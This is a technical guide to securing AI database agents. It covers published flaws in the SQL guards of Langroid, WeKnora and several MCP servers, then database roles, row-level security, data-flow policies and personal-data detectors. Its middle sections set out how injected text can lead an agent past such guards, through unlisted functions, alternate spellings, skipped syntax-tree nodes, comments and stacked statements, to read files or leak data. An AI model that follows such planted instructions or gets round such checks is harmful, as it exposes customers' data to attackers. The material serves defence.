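| It blocks a list of dangerous functions | a related function that nobody listed | permit only listed functions |
| It skips some types of node in the syntax tree | whatever those nodes contain | visit every node and refuse unknown types |
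| It treats a function's argument as plain text | a query or file path inside that text | refuse such functions and withdraw the login's right to call them |
| It parses the query differently from the database | a statement the guard never saw | parse in the database's dialect and refuse ambiguous text |
| Its read-only mode covers only part of the input | later statements that change data | run one statement per call, under a login that can't write |

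### Three Langroid flaws in six weeks

Langroid is an open-source framework for building applications on language models. Its SQL agent, SQLChatAgent, originally ran whatever SQL the model wrote. GitLab's advisory *CVE-2026-25879* (May 27, 2026) describes how an attacker could exploit this. In the finder's demonstration, a chat message led the model DeepSeek-V3 to write a PostgreSQL command that starts other programs on the database's machine. The command ran because the agent was logged in as `postgres`, normally the administrator account. The flaw has a severity score of 9.8 out of 10.

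The person who found the flaw suggested allowing only certain types of statement and blocking dangerous commands, and Langroid did both in version 0.63.0. The new guard uses sqlglot, the parser Airflow also uses, to reject every statement except SELECT. It also checks the query's text against 17 patterns that match known ways to read files, start programs or load extensions. Developers can turn the guard off for deployments they trust.

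The SELECT-only rule stopped the original attack, which relied on other types of statement. But a SELECT query can call functions, and some PostgreSQL functions read files on the server. Only the 17 patterns could block those functions, and they did so by individual name. OSV's *GHSA-pmch-g965-grmr* (2026), an entry in a public database of open-source flaws, lists ten PostgreSQL functions that read files, list directories or reveal where the logs are. The patterns matched three of them. This flaw is CVE-2026-50180.

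The researcher who reported it, tonghuaroot, ran five of the missing functions through the released check. All five passed, and one returned the contents of a test file when run on a temporary PostgreSQL server. The test called the check directly, without a model, so it shows what the guard would approve but not how often an attacker could persuade a model to write such a query.

The advisory suggested two fixes. Langroid could widen its patterns to match the beginning of a function's name, which would cover whole families of functions, including any that PostgreSQL adds later. Alternatively, it could read the function names from the syntax tree, which sqlglot had already built to determine the statement type. The advisory noted that comments and odd spacing don't affect the tree, but it called the wider patterns "sufficient" for closing the immediate gap. Langroid widened the patterns in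 version 0.64.0.

OSV published that advisory on July 2. On July 9, the US government's National Vulnerability Database added *CVE-2026-54760 Detail*, which describes a way around the wider patterns. They matched a function's name followed by an opening bracket, with nothing but spaces in between. PostgreSQL also accepts a name in quotation marks, a name with its schema in front, and a comment between the name and the bracket. In each case it calls the same function, and the query still counts as a SELECT. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2577* (2026) describes a test in which the guard blocked the plain form but allowed three variants, all of which returned a test file from PostgreSQL 16. Version 0.65.1 fixed the flaw.

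Each patch blocked the queries in the latest report but kept the method that had missed them. The original patterns listed known functions, so the next researcher looked for unlisted ones. The wider patterns covered those names but matched only one way of writing them, so the next report showed queries that wrote them differently. The July 2 advisory proposed seven new test cases, but all came from the forms it had just reported, so a guard can pass them without handling any other spelling. Langroid's code is public, so an attacker can read the current patterns and look for a query that none of them matches.

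### What checking the syntax tree changes

In a syntax tree, a function call is a single node that stores the function's name apart from any quotation marks, comments or schema. According to SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-54760*, Langroid 0.65.1 walks the tree, converts every function name to lower case without quotation marks or schema, and compares it with a list of forbidden functions. All the spellings that PostgreSQL treats as the same function then produce the same name, so rewriting the call doesn't help an attacker, and the developers no longer have to predict every way of writing it.

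The change doesn't solve the problem behind CVE-2026-50180, because Langroid still checks function names against a block-list. A function passes if it isn't on the list, for example because it came with an extension or the company wrote it. Airflow avoids this by permitting only listed functions.

Langroid's own history supports the stricter approach. SQLite, a small database that many applications embed, has an ATTACH DATABASE command that opens a second database file. The word DATABASE is optional, but one of Langroid's forbidden patterns matched only the two-word form. The guard still refused the short form because Langroid permitted only SELECT statements by default. The gap exposed only developers who had added this type of statement to their permitted list.

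### Parts of the tree that the guard skips

WeKnora, Tencent's open-source framework for searching documents with a language model, already checked each query's syntax tree. Its database tool compared the tables in the query with an allow-list, looked for dangerous functions and searched the text for suspicious keywords. But OSV's *CVE-2026-30860* (2026), published in March with a severity of 9.9, reports that the guard didn't look inside PostgreSQL's array expressions, which pack a list of values into one column, or row expressions, which group several values together.

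According to Miggo, an application security company, the code that walked the tree had no rule for these two types of node, so it skipped them without examining their contents. An attacker could have the model write a query that read `knowledge_bases`, a table on the allow-list, and contained a forbidden function inside an array. The query correctly passed the table check because it read only a permitted table. The keyword search found nothing, and the database ran the function.

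This gave the attacker access to files on the server. By combining several functions, the attacker could also run their own code there with the database user's privileges. OSV describes the attacker as unauthenticated, although the severity score is based on an attacker with a basic account. WeKnora's developers fixed the flaw in version 0.2.12.

The parser produced a correct tree, but the guard read only part of it. Other guards can make the same mistake when they check tables. A subquery can also sit inside an array, so a guard that collects table names without looking inside arrays could miss a reference to `api_tokens`. A guard is safer if it visits the contents of every node by default and refuses any node type it has no rule for. If the developers forget a type, or a new version of PostgreSQL adds one, the guard then refuses a harmless query instead of approving a harmful one.

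OffSeq's *CVE-2026-85620* describes a similar gap in Postgres MCP Pro, whose restricted mode didn't check function names in one part of the query. As of early December 2026, OffSeq listed no fixed version and advised operators to restrict access to the software.

### Arguments that contain a query or a file path

Some functions treat a text argument as a query, a file path or the address of another server. The syntax tree of such a call contains only the function's name and the text value.

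Suppose the support application's chatbot writes a query that reads the tickets table and also calls a function that sends a second query to another database. If the text of the second query mentions `api_tokens`, the guard treats it as a text value rather than a table reference. The guard can't refuse every query that contains that word, because a legitimate search for it produces the same kind of value. Parsing every text value as SQL wouldn't solve the problem, because a query can assemble the text from pieces while it runs, after the guard has checked it.

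Even a complete walk of a correct parse tree therefore can't show what these functions will read, so the guard has to decide by the function's name alone, and a block-list can easily miss a function. SQL Server has two closely related functions that read data through a connection to another server, and Langroid's 17 patterns blocked only one. AWS had a similar problem with its PostgreSQL MCP server. HOL's *CVE-2026-85787* reports that version 1.1.7 strengthened that server's block-list against functions that query another database.

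The database can restrict function calls more reliably than a table guard can. In PostgreSQL, the best-known functions for querying other databases belong to an optional extension, which an administrator can leave out. Administrators can also withdraw a login's right to call a particular function. The company's own functions need review too, because a function written for a reporting page may read the customers table even though the chatbot's query contains only the function's name.

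### When the parser and the database disagree

A guard can check every node and still approve a query it should block if its parser and the database interpret the text differently. Comments are a common cause. MySQL runs the text inside one kind of comment so that programmers can write scripts that work on several database systems. If the guard's parser discards all comments, the guard would check a shorter statement than the one MySQL runs.

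AWS's bulletin *CVE-2026-85788* (September 9, 2026) reports a flaw of this general type in its MCP server for MySQL. Under certain conditions, comments inside a statement let the statement past the server's read-only check. Executable comments are the most likely cause, but the bulletin doesn't explain the mechanism. AWS fixed the flaw in version 1.0.23. It called the read-only mode a "best-effort safeguard" and described the MySQL login's permissions as the effective boundary.

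The dialect setting matters for the same reason. When Langroid's parser was set to PostgreSQL, it couldn't parse SQLite's short command for opening a second file, so the guard refused the query. When it was set to SQLite, the parser recognized the command and the guard refused it as a forbidden type. The PostgreSQL setting gave the right result only because the guard refused text it couldn't parse. A guard that lets unparsed text through, perhaps to avoid annoying users, gives an attacker a reason to write queries that only the database can parse.

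Airflow refuses all comments, which removes one source of difference between how the guard and the database read a query. Developers can also have the guard strip out the comments, rebuild the query from its parse tree and send the rebuilt version to the database. The database then runs what the guard examined, although a parser that misreads a construct may rebuild it wrongly and break a legitimate query.

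### Read-only modes that cover only part of the input

Many database tools for agents promise read-only access. This matters for data theft mainly because an attacker can use a write to carry data out, as in the Supabase demonstration.

Anthropic's reference MCP server for PostgreSQL, the example it published for other developers, made such a promise. Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) is the finder's account of how it failed. For each call, the server did the following:

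1. It took a connection to the database from a shared pool.
2. It opened a read-only transaction, a group of operations during which PostgreSQL refuses any change to the data.
3. It ran the model's text.
4. It ended the transaction and returned the connection to the pool.

The weakness was in the third step, where the library that sent the text to PostgreSQL accepted several statements at once, separated by semicolons. If one statement ended the transaction early, PostgreSQL ran the statements after it without the restriction. A chat user could therefore change or delete whatever the server's login was allowed to change.

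Datadog's patch sends the SQL as a prepared statement, which PostgreSQL limits to a single statement, so the SQL can no longer end the transaction and then run something else. The patch also closes the connection after every call, because an attacker can do some damage without write permission. Settings that an attacker changes on a shared connection stay in force for the next user. Datadog showed that an attacker could set a time limit of one millisecond, after which other people's queries failed until the server replaced the connection. Datadog recommends a restricted login in any case, but notes that it wouldn't have prevented this attack.

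A researcher unknown to Datadog had reported the flaw on November 27, 2024, eight days after the server's release. Datadog reported it again on April 1, 2025, with a patch that it also gave to Zed Industries, which maintained its own version of the server. Zed released the fix on April 9 as version 0.1.4. Anthropic corrected its source code on May 29 and archived the project the same day, but never released a corrected package. In August 2025, the old package still had about 21,000 downloads a week. That count includes automated installations, so the number of people at risk is unknown.

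The mistake recurred in 2026 in ProxySQL, software that sits between applications and their databases. It offered agents a tool for running read-only SQL. Sawicki reports in *CVE-2026-48774* that the tool checked the whole SQL text against a weak block-list, then ran it on a connection that permitted several statements. A query that changed data could therefore follow a harmless one.

AWS's PostgreSQL server also relied on a block-list for its read-only mode, and in September AWS announced two ways around it. AWS's *CVE-2026-85787* (2026) reports that the list was incomplete, so an attacker could change data. HOL identifies the missing entry as a function that changes a database session's settings, which include PostgreSQL's own read-only mode.

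AWS's *CVE-2026-87911* (2026) concerns a command that passes a table's contents to another program on the database's machine. PostgreSQL permits this command in a read-only transaction because it changes nothing in the database, but it can still send data out, since the other program may have network access. The attacker didn't need access to the MCP server either, because they could plant the command in content that the server processed while an authorized user was working, as the ticket writer would. AWS fixed both flaws in version 1.1.7, which HOL dates to June 25, more than two months before the bulletins appeared.

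### What a bypass yields

The damage from any of these flaws depends on the login that the agent uses. According to AWS, CVE-2026-87911 affects only PostgreSQL servers that a company runs itself, and only when the login is an administrator or has a special right to start programs. With any other login, the database rejects the command even though the guard has approved it. Suppose an attacker gets past the support application's guard and can run any SQL. The table compares what the attacker could do with a narrow login, which can only read tickets and orders, and with an administrator login.

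| What the attacker tries | Narrow login | Administrator login |
|---|---|---|
| Read `api_tokens` or `customers` | refused | works |
| Read every customer's tickets and orders | works, unless the database also limits rows | works, even with row-level security |
| Change or delete records | refused | works |
| Read files on the server | refused | works for any file that PostgreSQL itself can read |
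| Start programs on the server | refused | works if the company runs its own server |
| Disrupt other users' queries | possible on a shared connection | works, and can end their sessions |

According to OSV, the readable files can include the database's configuration, saved passwords and the private keys that protect its network connections. These could let an attacker into other systems. Using a cloud-hosted database removes part of this risk, but AWS warns that the main account on its hosted databases still bypasses row-level security and can read stored credentials.

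Functions are a common exception to the limits on a database login. PostgreSQL lets a company write functions that run with their owner's permissions instead of the caller's. If such a function reads the customers table and the chatbot's login is allowed to call it, the database will return the data even if the login can't read the table directly.

All three Langroid demonstrations used an administrator login, so they show the worst case. The researcher who reported CVE-2026-54760 rated it high but not critical, while GitHub gave it a critical score of 9.3. OSV's advisory for CVE-2026-50180 says that logins on self-managed PostgreSQL servers often have administrator rights, but gives no figures.

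The support application's service account can't read files or start programs, but it can read all four tables, so a single flaw in the guard would expose every customer's phone number and secret token.

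## Access limits enforced by the database

A table guard has to predict how the database will interpret a query. The database itself checks the login's permissions on each table and function after it has parsed the query and resolved the names, but before it reads any rows. An unusual spelling or a subquery hidden in an array makes no difference, because the check applies to the table that the database is about to open.

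The check doesn't depend on the model's judgment either. *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control* (2026) defines the right decision for a question as "allow" if the role holds every permission that an expert's correct query needs, Perm(Y*) ⊆ Π. A model has to estimate this from the question, while the database applies the same test to the query it receives, even if an attacker caused the model to write it. According to *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025), text-to-SQL models generally rely on database permissions to filter their queries later. That filtering doesn't happen if the service account can read everything.

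### Logins and grants

PostgreSQL calls a login a role, and a new role can read a table only if someone has granted access. The support application's chatbot currently uses the same service account as the other pages. Giving it two narrow logins takes three commands:

```sql
CREATE ROLE chat_customer LOGIN;
CREATE ROLE chat_staff LOGIN;
GRANT SELECT ON tickets, orders TO chat_customer, chat_staff;
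```

The application connects as `chat_customer` for customer chats and as `chat_staff` for employee chats. Neither login can read `customers` or `api_tokens`, and neither can change data. As with an allow-list, neither login can read a new table until someone grants it access. The grants don't hide table names, which any PostgreSQL login can look up in the system catalog.

A grant can also cover single columns. In an example from PostgreSQL's *Row Security Policies*, ordinary users may read every column of a user table except the password hashes. When a user, Alice, queries all columns, the database rejects the entire query, but it answers when she names only the permitted ones. An SQL agent that queries all columns would get the same error and could retry with fewer. Developers have to grant only the permitted columns, because revoking one column after granting the whole table has no effect.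 2ndQuadrant's *GRANT*, a copy of PostgreSQL's reference page, warns that a column-level command leaves the table-level grant unchanged.

A view, which is a stored query that other queries can read like a table, can limit access in a similar way. A view of `customers` could show only names, or only the last digits of each phone number. PostgreSQL normally runs a view with the permissions of the view's owner, so `chat_staff` would need a grant on the view but not on the underlying table.

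### A rule for rows

With these grants, a customer can still ask for somebody else's orders. Row-level security closes that gap by attaching a condition to the table:

```sql
ALTER TABLE orders ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;

CREATE POLICY own_orders ON orders FOR SELECT TO chat_customer
  USING (customer_id = current_setting('app.customer_id')::int);

CREATE POLICY staff_orders ON orders FOR SELECT TO chat_staff
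  USING (true);
```

`app.customer_id` is a setting on the database connection. The application fills it in from the customer's web login before running the model's query. The second policy lets staff see every order, and the tickets table needs the same two policies. Once row-level security is on, a database login without a matching policy gets no rows, so the application's other pages would show no rows unless the service account owns the table or has its own policy.

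According to the PostgreSQL documentation, the database checks each row against the row security policy before it applies any condition or function from the query, except for functions guaranteed not to leak information. A query therefore can't use a function to inspect a row that the policy excludes.

With these rules in place, the earlier requests have the following results:

| Request | Login | Result |
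|---|---|---|
| Show the full contents of `customers` | `chat_customer` | permission denied |
| Claim to be customer 2 and ask for that customer's orders | `chat_customer` | no rows |
| Trigger a backdoor that drops the WHERE condition on orders | `chat_customer` | only the customer's own orders |
| List the tickets of customers who have an API token | `chat_staff` | permission denied for `api_tokens` |
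| Follow planted text that asks for every token | `chat_staff` | permission denied for `api_tokens` |
| Delete or change orders | either | permission denied |
| Read a file on the database server | either | permission denied for the function |
| Count orders for each day of the month with `generate_series` | `chat_staff` | the correct counts |

The last request is the harmless one that Airflow's guard blocked because it couldn't determine what the function would read. The database can run it because the login has permission for everything the query uses.

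A query fails with an error if the user lacks permission on a table, but a row-level rule silently leaves rows out of the result. A manager who may see only one region and asks for total sales will get that region's total, possibly without being told that it covers one region. This protects the data but can mislead the reader, so the application should state in its answer which rows the user can see. PostgreSQL's documentation warns that backups could omit rows unnoticed in the same way, and describes a setting that produces an error instead of silently filtering rows.

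### Replicas, time limits and row limits

A read-only replica is a copy of the database that follows the original and accepts no other changes. Planted text can't make an agent change an email address on the replica, even if the login has permission to write, and a slow query won't hold up the main application. A full replica still contains the original's secrets, so it does less to prevent an agent from reading them than a copy that leaves out `api_tokens`. Pedro and colleagues recommend keeping sensitive information in separate tables or databases that the model can't reach.

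Time limits mainly protect availability. When Wang and colleagues tested LAMBDA, an open-source agent, it had no way to cancel a running query. In one test it joined every row of a 13.8-million-row table with every row of another that size, about 190 trillion pairs, and stopped responding for 30 minutes. IT Brief Australia reports that administrators can cap the size, in bytes, of an agent's queries in BigQuery, Google's cloud data warehouse.

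A row limit reduces what one query can leak. An agent can get around a limit of 100 rows by querying the next 100, so the application also needs a limit per session. LangChain's default row limit is only an instruction in the prompt.

### Who is asking?

The rule for orders works only if the database can identify the customer who is chatting, which it can't do under a shared service account. Wang and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent for a data dictionary with sample rows from every tax table. The agent uses its shared account to open a restricted table of taxpayers' personal data and returns records that the user's own account could not open.

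Giving each person a database login solves this for employees. PostgreSQL's documentation shows a policy that lets managers see only accounts where the manager column equals `current_user`, the name of the login. Separate logins are awkward for an online shop with a million customers, so the example above uses a connection setting instead.

In PostgreSQL, keeping the customer number in a connection setting has a weakness, because a session can change its own settings. An attacker who got the model to call the function that changes settings, a kind of function missing from AWS's block-list, could act as customer 2 for the rest of the session or raise a time limit. The application can close this gap by setting the customer number again before each query, running one statement at a time, and revoking PUBLIC's right to call that function. The right has to be revoked there because PUBLIC is the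 group that includes every login, and the permission comes from it. Setting the number before each query also stops one customer's number from carrying over to the next on a shared connection.

Google Cloud's *Parameterized secure views overview* describes a version of this with the protections built in. It is a feature of AlloyDB, Google's PostgreSQL-compatible database, and Google recommends it for SQL translated from natural language. An administrator creates a view with a placeholder in its condition, such as `WHERE customer_id = $@app_end_userid`. The application sends the model's query and the customer number separately, and the database fills in the placeholder. All customers share one database role, which can read the view but not the table.

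According to Google Cloud's *Manage application data security using AlloyDB parameterized secure views*, such a query can't change data or settings, or open a second connection through certain extensions. It also can't call the feature from inside itself, which would let the model choose a different customer number. EXPLAIN is off by default because query plans can reveal information about hidden rows. Documentation for a related tool, Google's *alloydb-ai-nl Tool*, strongly recommends supplying the user's identity through parameters that the model never sees, which prevents the "I am now user 2" attack.

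### How commercial assistants handle identity

Assistants for employees can usually run each query with the permissions of the person who asked. Databricks' assistant Genie uses two credentials, according to Databricks' *Create and manage a Genie Agent*. It gets computing power through the login of whoever set up the agent, so users don't need access to that computing power. Access to data always depends on the user's permissions in Unity Catalog, Databricks' data access system. Row filters work like the policy above, and column masks replace values such as email addresses. A question about data the user can't read gets an empty response.

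Jung, in *How to ground Genie Agents in both structured data and documents*, describes two regional managers at a fictional retailer who ask the same question about their top-selling product. The agent has the same instructions for both, but each manager gets an answer from their own region's orders, with customers' email addresses masked. Group memberships come from the company's staff directory, so a manager who changes region sees the new region's rows without anyone editing the agent. This is a vendor's illustration, but it is consistent with tests by Wang and colleagues in which forged access claims failed on Databricks.

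BigQuery's data agents also act with the user's permissions, according to Google Cloud's *Create data agents*. Snowflake documents that queries from Cortex Analyst follow its role-based access control, in which administrators give permissions to roles and assign the roles to users.

The user's identity can get lost when someone reaches the same data another way:

- **Outside access to Genie.** Jung warns that a program calling Genie through its interface or an MCP server may log in as a service principal, an account for software. The user's own limits then may not apply.
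- **Gemini Enterprise.** In *BigQuery table in Gemini Enterprise is fully accessible despite no access permissions*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a reply explains that this assistant read BigQuery through its own service account. The reply is not official documentation, and the product may have changed.
- **Document search in Snowflake.** Anyone who can call a Cortex Search service can retrieve any passage in it, according to Immuta's *How to Build a Governed RAG Agent in Snowflake*. Immuta sells access-control software, so it has an interest in pointing this out. CoWork, Snowflake's assistant, uses both kinds of search, and a row policy on a table would not carry over to documents.

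Running an agent with the user's permissions can also give it too much power. Classmethod, a cloud consultancy, notes that Snowflake's agent CoCo could do whatever the user's role allowed, including creating tables. It could also switch to another of the user's roles if asked. A confirmation box appeared, but administrators couldn't forbid the switch in advance. Snowflake has since introduced a restricted session scope to limit such sessions. The user's permissions should therefore be the upper limit for an agent, and a task such as summarizing tickets needs only a small part of them.

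### What can undo row-level rules

PostgreSQL doesn't apply row-level security to administrators or to any role with the BYPASSRLS attribute. Row-level security didn't help in the Supabase demonstration because the coding assistant used an exempt login.

PostgreSQL also normally exempts a table's owner. If the support application created its own tables, its service account owns them, and the policy on orders doesn't apply to it. The owner can remove this exemption with FORCE ROW LEVEL SECURITY but can also restore it, so a separate login for the chatbot is safer.

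A login that is subject to the rules can get around them by calling one of the functions described above that run with their owner's permissions, and PostgreSQL lets every login call a new function by default. A view can also get around the rules. If an administrator creates a view of all orders and grants `chat_customer` access to it, the policy on orders doesn't filter the results by customer, because the view reads the table as the administrator. PostgreSQL 15 added the `security_invoker` option, which makes a view use the caller's permissions instead.

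Policies can also weaken each other. PostgreSQL combines ordinary policies with OR, so a row is visible if any of them allows it. If a developer adds a policy to the orders table for a public sales counter, with the condition `true`, and forgets to name a role, the policy applies to every login and each customer can read all orders again. A RESTRICTIVE policy avoids this because PostgreSQL combines it with the others using AND.

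Other gaps affect only logins that can write. Checks for duplicate values ignore row-level rules, so an error when inserting a customer number can reveal that a hidden row already uses it. A policy that looks up a user's clearance in another table can briefly use an old value while an administrator is changing it. However, the documented case needs a query that locks rows, which a login with only SELECT can't run.

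Jung advises validating such rules by asking the same question as a member of each group and comparing the answers, rather than by reading the rules. The test should be repeated whenever a policy or group changes.

### Rewriting the query in the framework

Developers can impose a similar row condition without touching the database. LangShield, a set of extensions to LangChain by Pedro and colleagues, intercepts the model's query and replaces each sensitive table with a subquery that contains only permitted rows. If user 5 gets the model to write `SELECT email FROM users`, LangShield changes it to:

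```sql
SELECT email FROM (
  SELECT * FROM users WHERE user_id = 5
) AS users_alias
```

The database runs the inner query first, so the outer one can return only user 5's address. The application supplies the number 5, and a configuration file lists the sensitive tables and their conditions. In the researchers' tests, this stopped the request for the whole users table and the attempt to pose as user 2. It did not stop the attacks that changed data. For those, they used the filter that permits only SELECT.

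Rewriting took 1.87 milliseconds on average, a delay users wouldn't notice, compared with 0.7 milliseconds for the SELECT filter and about 430 for the researchers' model that checks results for planted instructions. The researchers expect they could speed up the parser, which is written in Python.

LangShield's developers considered database roles but didn't adopt them because they wanted a defense that works inside the framework. LangShield has to find every reference to a table, so it can fail in the same ways as a table guard, and the query then runs without the added condition. A table missing from LangShield's configuration file is unprotected, whereas a database role can't read a table until someone grants it access. Rewriting queries makes most sense as an extra layer, or for a database such as SQLite, which has no logins to restrict.

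LangShield can also load the user's own records into the prompt before the first question, so the model may not need to query the database for them. This stopped the same two attacks in the tests, but it suits only small amounts of data, because every record makes each model call longer and more expensive.

### Data flow control

A grant or row-level rule determines which data a person may read. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* proposes rules about what a query may do with that data, which it calls data flow control. For example, a user may have permission to read every ticket, but text that nobody has checked should not reach a model's prompt. In the paper's policy language, FlowGuard, the rule for tickets would be:

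```
POLICY OVER tickets
CONSTRAINT bool_and(sanitized)
ON FAIL KILL ROW
```

Each ticket has a `sanitized` column, which is false until a person or a program has checked the text. The constraint requires every ticket that contributed to a result row to have been checked, and the system drops any row that fails it. The ticket writer's message therefore can't reach the model until it has passed the check. An administrator sets the policy once, and it applies to every agent that uses the database.

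The system must track which stored rows produced each row of the result. Database researchers call these source rows, and how they were combined, the result row's provenance. If a result row shows that customer a has two orders, b₁ and b₂, its provenance is a×b₁ + a×b₂, where × stands for a join and + for combining rows in the count. To save time, the database might count the orders before joining them to the customer, which gives a×(b₁ + b₂). FlowGuard multiplies this out so that the policy decision is the same either way.

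Recording provenance for every row would be slow, so FlowGuard rewrites the query to compute only what the policy needs. Another policy in the paper forbids school statistics that mix ethnic groups. To enforce it, the rewritten query counts the distinct ethnicities in each group of students while it computes the statistics, and a final step stops the query if any count isn't one.

The paper measured how much time enforcing a policy added to queries from TPC-H, a standard database benchmark. The policy dropped any result based on fewer than 1,500 rows. The added time was close to zero for most queries, and consistently at least ten times less than for two systems that record provenance. These early tests measured only speed, not whether the policy on unchecked text stops an attack or how many useful answers it removes.

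This policy could remove many harmless results. A query that counts all tickets returns a single row that depends on every ticket, so one unchecked ticket would remove the count, even though a number can't carry an injection. The paper calls the policy conservative and proposes, as future work, removing the offending input rows instead of the whole result. The policy also depends on the check that marks a ticket as safe. If that check is a pattern search, an attacker only has to write text that the patterns miss.

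*Data Flow Control* (2026) develops the approach further with Passant, a prototype that enforces such policies on any relational database by rewriting queries. This avoids recording provenance, which the paper says adds between 20% and 10,000 times the normal running time. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* had left open how to control data that passes through several queries or into other tools. *Environment Steering* (2026) addresses the second problem by treating each action an agent proposes, such as sending a message, as a row to check before the action takes effect. One of its policies lets an agent reveal private data only if it belongs to the current user. When an action breaks a policy, the agent gets an explanation and can try again.

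Software applies these policies the same way every time, but some policies need a judgment about meaning, such as whether a text is private. *Agentic Data Environments* (2026) lets a policy call a language model to make that judgment, and the model can be wrong. All these systems depend on rewriting queries, so like LangShield they need to interpret each query as the database does.

### What a permitted reader can still leak

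Database permissions limit what an attacker can reach through a user's session, but they don't control what happens to the rows after they are read. The attack by Naik and colleagues showed that planted text can make an agent pass on data that its user is allowed to read. Supabase therefore calls prompt injection its main concern even in read-only mode with row-level security. In the support application, `chat_staff` can read every ticket, so other customers' messages remain exposed. Totals that a user is allowed to query can also reveal individual values, as explained below.

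A narrower login for each task would reduce the loss. For example, a policy could limit a session that only summarizes new tickets to those from the past day, so planted text could expose one day's messages instead of several years' worth. But the session still has to read the message column, including any phone numbers and passwords customers typed there.

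## How personal data and credentials are detected in outputs

Phone numbers and passwords in customers' tickets stay readable even under strict database permissions. Developers can look for them with a detector, a program that searches text for personal data or credentials and reports the type and position of each item it finds. The application can then hide the item or block the message.

### Where a detector can sit

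A developer can scan text at any of several points between the database and the reader. *PerceptFence* (Negi and Beshane, 2026), designed to protect assistants that watch a user's screen, separates what the model may observe, what the system may retain and what the assistant may say. The same division works for a database assistant, with tool calls as an additional point to scan.

| Position | What a detector can catch there | What it misses |
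|---|---|---|
| Rows, before the model reads them | values as customers typed them | values that the query has already altered or split |
| The model's reply | whatever the user is about to read | data that leaves through a tool call |
| Tool calls, before they run | data in an e-mail, a web address or a new database record | data in the reply |
| Logs | copies of all of the above, if the application records them | nothing, but it finds a leak only after the event |

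Scanning the rows before they reach the model gives the strongest protection, because the model can't leak a value it never received. The provider of a hosted model doesn't receive the value either. But the model also can't use the value, so if the application hides every phone number, the chatbot can't tell an employee which number to call.

Scanning the reply lets the model work with the full data, but it misses leaks through tools like those in the *Silent Egress* tests.

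A detector can recognize a phone number but can't determine who is allowed to see it. The application can partly solve this by comparing each detected value with the logged-in customer's own record and letting matches through.

A log scanner can reveal a leak but can't undo it. If it runs before the application writes each entry, it also keeps the logs from becoming a second store of sensitive data. The audit log in *PerceptFence* records the action taken and, instead of the sensitive value, a digest (a short fingerprint computed from that value). A plain digest protects a phone number poorly because anyone with the log could compute the digest of every possible number and look for a match. Adding a secret key to the calculation prevents this.

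### Known columns and free text

If a column always holds phone numbers, a rule can mask the whole column, including numbers in unusual formats, so the application doesn't need to detect them. The rule has to apply to the stored column, not the column name in the result, because a query can return `phone` under the name `note`. The column masks and restricted views described above work this way, since the database applies them when it reads the table.

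The message column in the tickets table needs detection because a phone number can appear anywhere in it, or not at all. Free text like this is harder to classify than a column that holds one type of data. If nearly every entry in a column looks like a phone number, the column probably holds phone numbers, but a single number in a sentence has no similar entries to compare it with. According to Microsoft's *Supported classifications*, the company's data-cataloging service, Purview, looks for person names, US phone numbers and dates of birth in structured data such as SQL tables, but not in documents.

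### Patterns, checksums and context words

The oldest method is a pattern, usually a regular expression, which describes the form of a value, such as sixteen digits with optional spaces. Many identifiers also contain a check digit, which lets software reject most numbers that merely have the right length. Payment cards use the Luhn check. For 4111 1111 1111 1111, a well-known test number, it works as follows:

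1. Starting from the right, double every second digit. This turns the 4 into 8 and seven of the 1s into 2s.
2. Subtract 9 from any result above 9. There are none here.
3. Add everything up. The doubled digits give 8 + 14 = 22, and the eight remaining 1s bring the total to 30.
4. Accept the number if the total is divisible by 10, as 30 is.

Changing any single digit of a card number makes the Luhn check fail. One in ten random numbers still passes, so a database full of sixteen-digit order numbers would produce many false alarms.

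Some identifiers have no check digit. Microsoft's *PII entities supported by Presidio* lists the detection methods used by Presidio, an open-source toolkit that Microsoft originally developed for finding and hiding personal data. Presidio uses a checksum for payment cards, international bank account numbers and British health service numbers. For US Social Security numbers and US bank account numbers, it relies only on a pattern and the surrounding words. The bank account pattern matches any number of 8 to 17 digits.

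Presidio can use nearby words to raise its confidence in a weak pattern match. Microsoft's *Example 6* detects US ZIP codes, which are usually just five digits. The pattern gets a confidence score of only 0.01 because it matches any five-digit number. If the word "zip" appears nearby, Presidio adds 0.35, which gives 0.36, and then raises the score to 0.4, the minimum for a match supported by context. The developer decides which scores are high enough to act on.

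Presidio also accepts context from outside the text, such as a column name. In the example, the sentence "My code is 90210" gets the higher score because it comes from a column called `zip`. A text-to-SQL application could also pass in column names, but it should take them from the schema, since the model can rename columns in its query.

A checksum and the surrounding text can give conflicting evidence about whether a number is a card number. The definition of a card number in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (Hsu and Berlin, 2026) excludes "Your order number is 4111 1111 1111 1111", although the digits pass the Luhn check. It includes "My credit card number is 1234-5678-9012-3456", although those digits fail. The detector judges the context, and a later step handles checksums. A detector that required a valid checksum would miss a card number with a typing error or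 with some digits hidden.

### Trained models that label text

No pattern can describe people's names, so detectors find them with models trained on examples in which people or other software have marked the personal data. Because these models also use the surrounding sentence, they can tell a card number from an order number without a fixed list of context words.

Many of them label every token. OpenAI (2026) released one called Privacy Filter in April, with eight categories, including people, phone numbers, account numbers and secrets. For each category, a token can begin an item, continue it, end it or be the whole item. Together with a label for ordinary text, this gives 8 × 4 + 1 = 33 possible labels. In "Ben Morgan lives at 12 3rd St.", treating each word as a token, the correct labels are:

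| Ben | Morgan | lives | at | 12 | 3rd | St. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| begin person | end person | ordinary | ordinary | begin address | continue address | end address |

Privacy Filter searches for the most likely sequence of labels that obeys the rules, because choosing the most likely label for each token separately could mark the end of an item that never began. Developers can adjust this search to mark more text, which catches more items, or less text, which causes fewer false alarms.

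Other models score whole stretches of text, according to *Meddies-PII* (2026), which presents a detector for clinical records. With models of this kind in the GLiNER family, the developer supplies the category names along with the text, so adding a category such as "loyalty card number" doesn't require retraining. Hsu and Berlin point out that most popular versions reprocess those names with every input, which slows each check.

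| Model | Year | Parameters | Categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's GLiNER-PII | 2025 | 445 million | supplied by the developer |
| OpenAI's Privacy Filter | 2026 | 1.5 billion, about 50 million active per token | eight, fixed |
| GLiNER2-PII | 2026 | 307 million | supplied by the developer |
| Hsu and Berlin's detector | 2026 | 141 million | twelve, fixed |

Hsu and Berlin plan to release their model. *RedactionBench* (2026) lists further GLiNER models for personal data from Gretel and Knowledgator.

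These models also differ in what they label as personal. Privacy Filter flags phone numbers linked to a private person, while Hsu and Berlin's detector also flags company numbers and leaves the filtering to the application. In the support application, the narrower definition would leave the shop's own hotline readable in every ticket. The broader one would make the rules easier to change later, because the developers could filter the results differently without training a new model.

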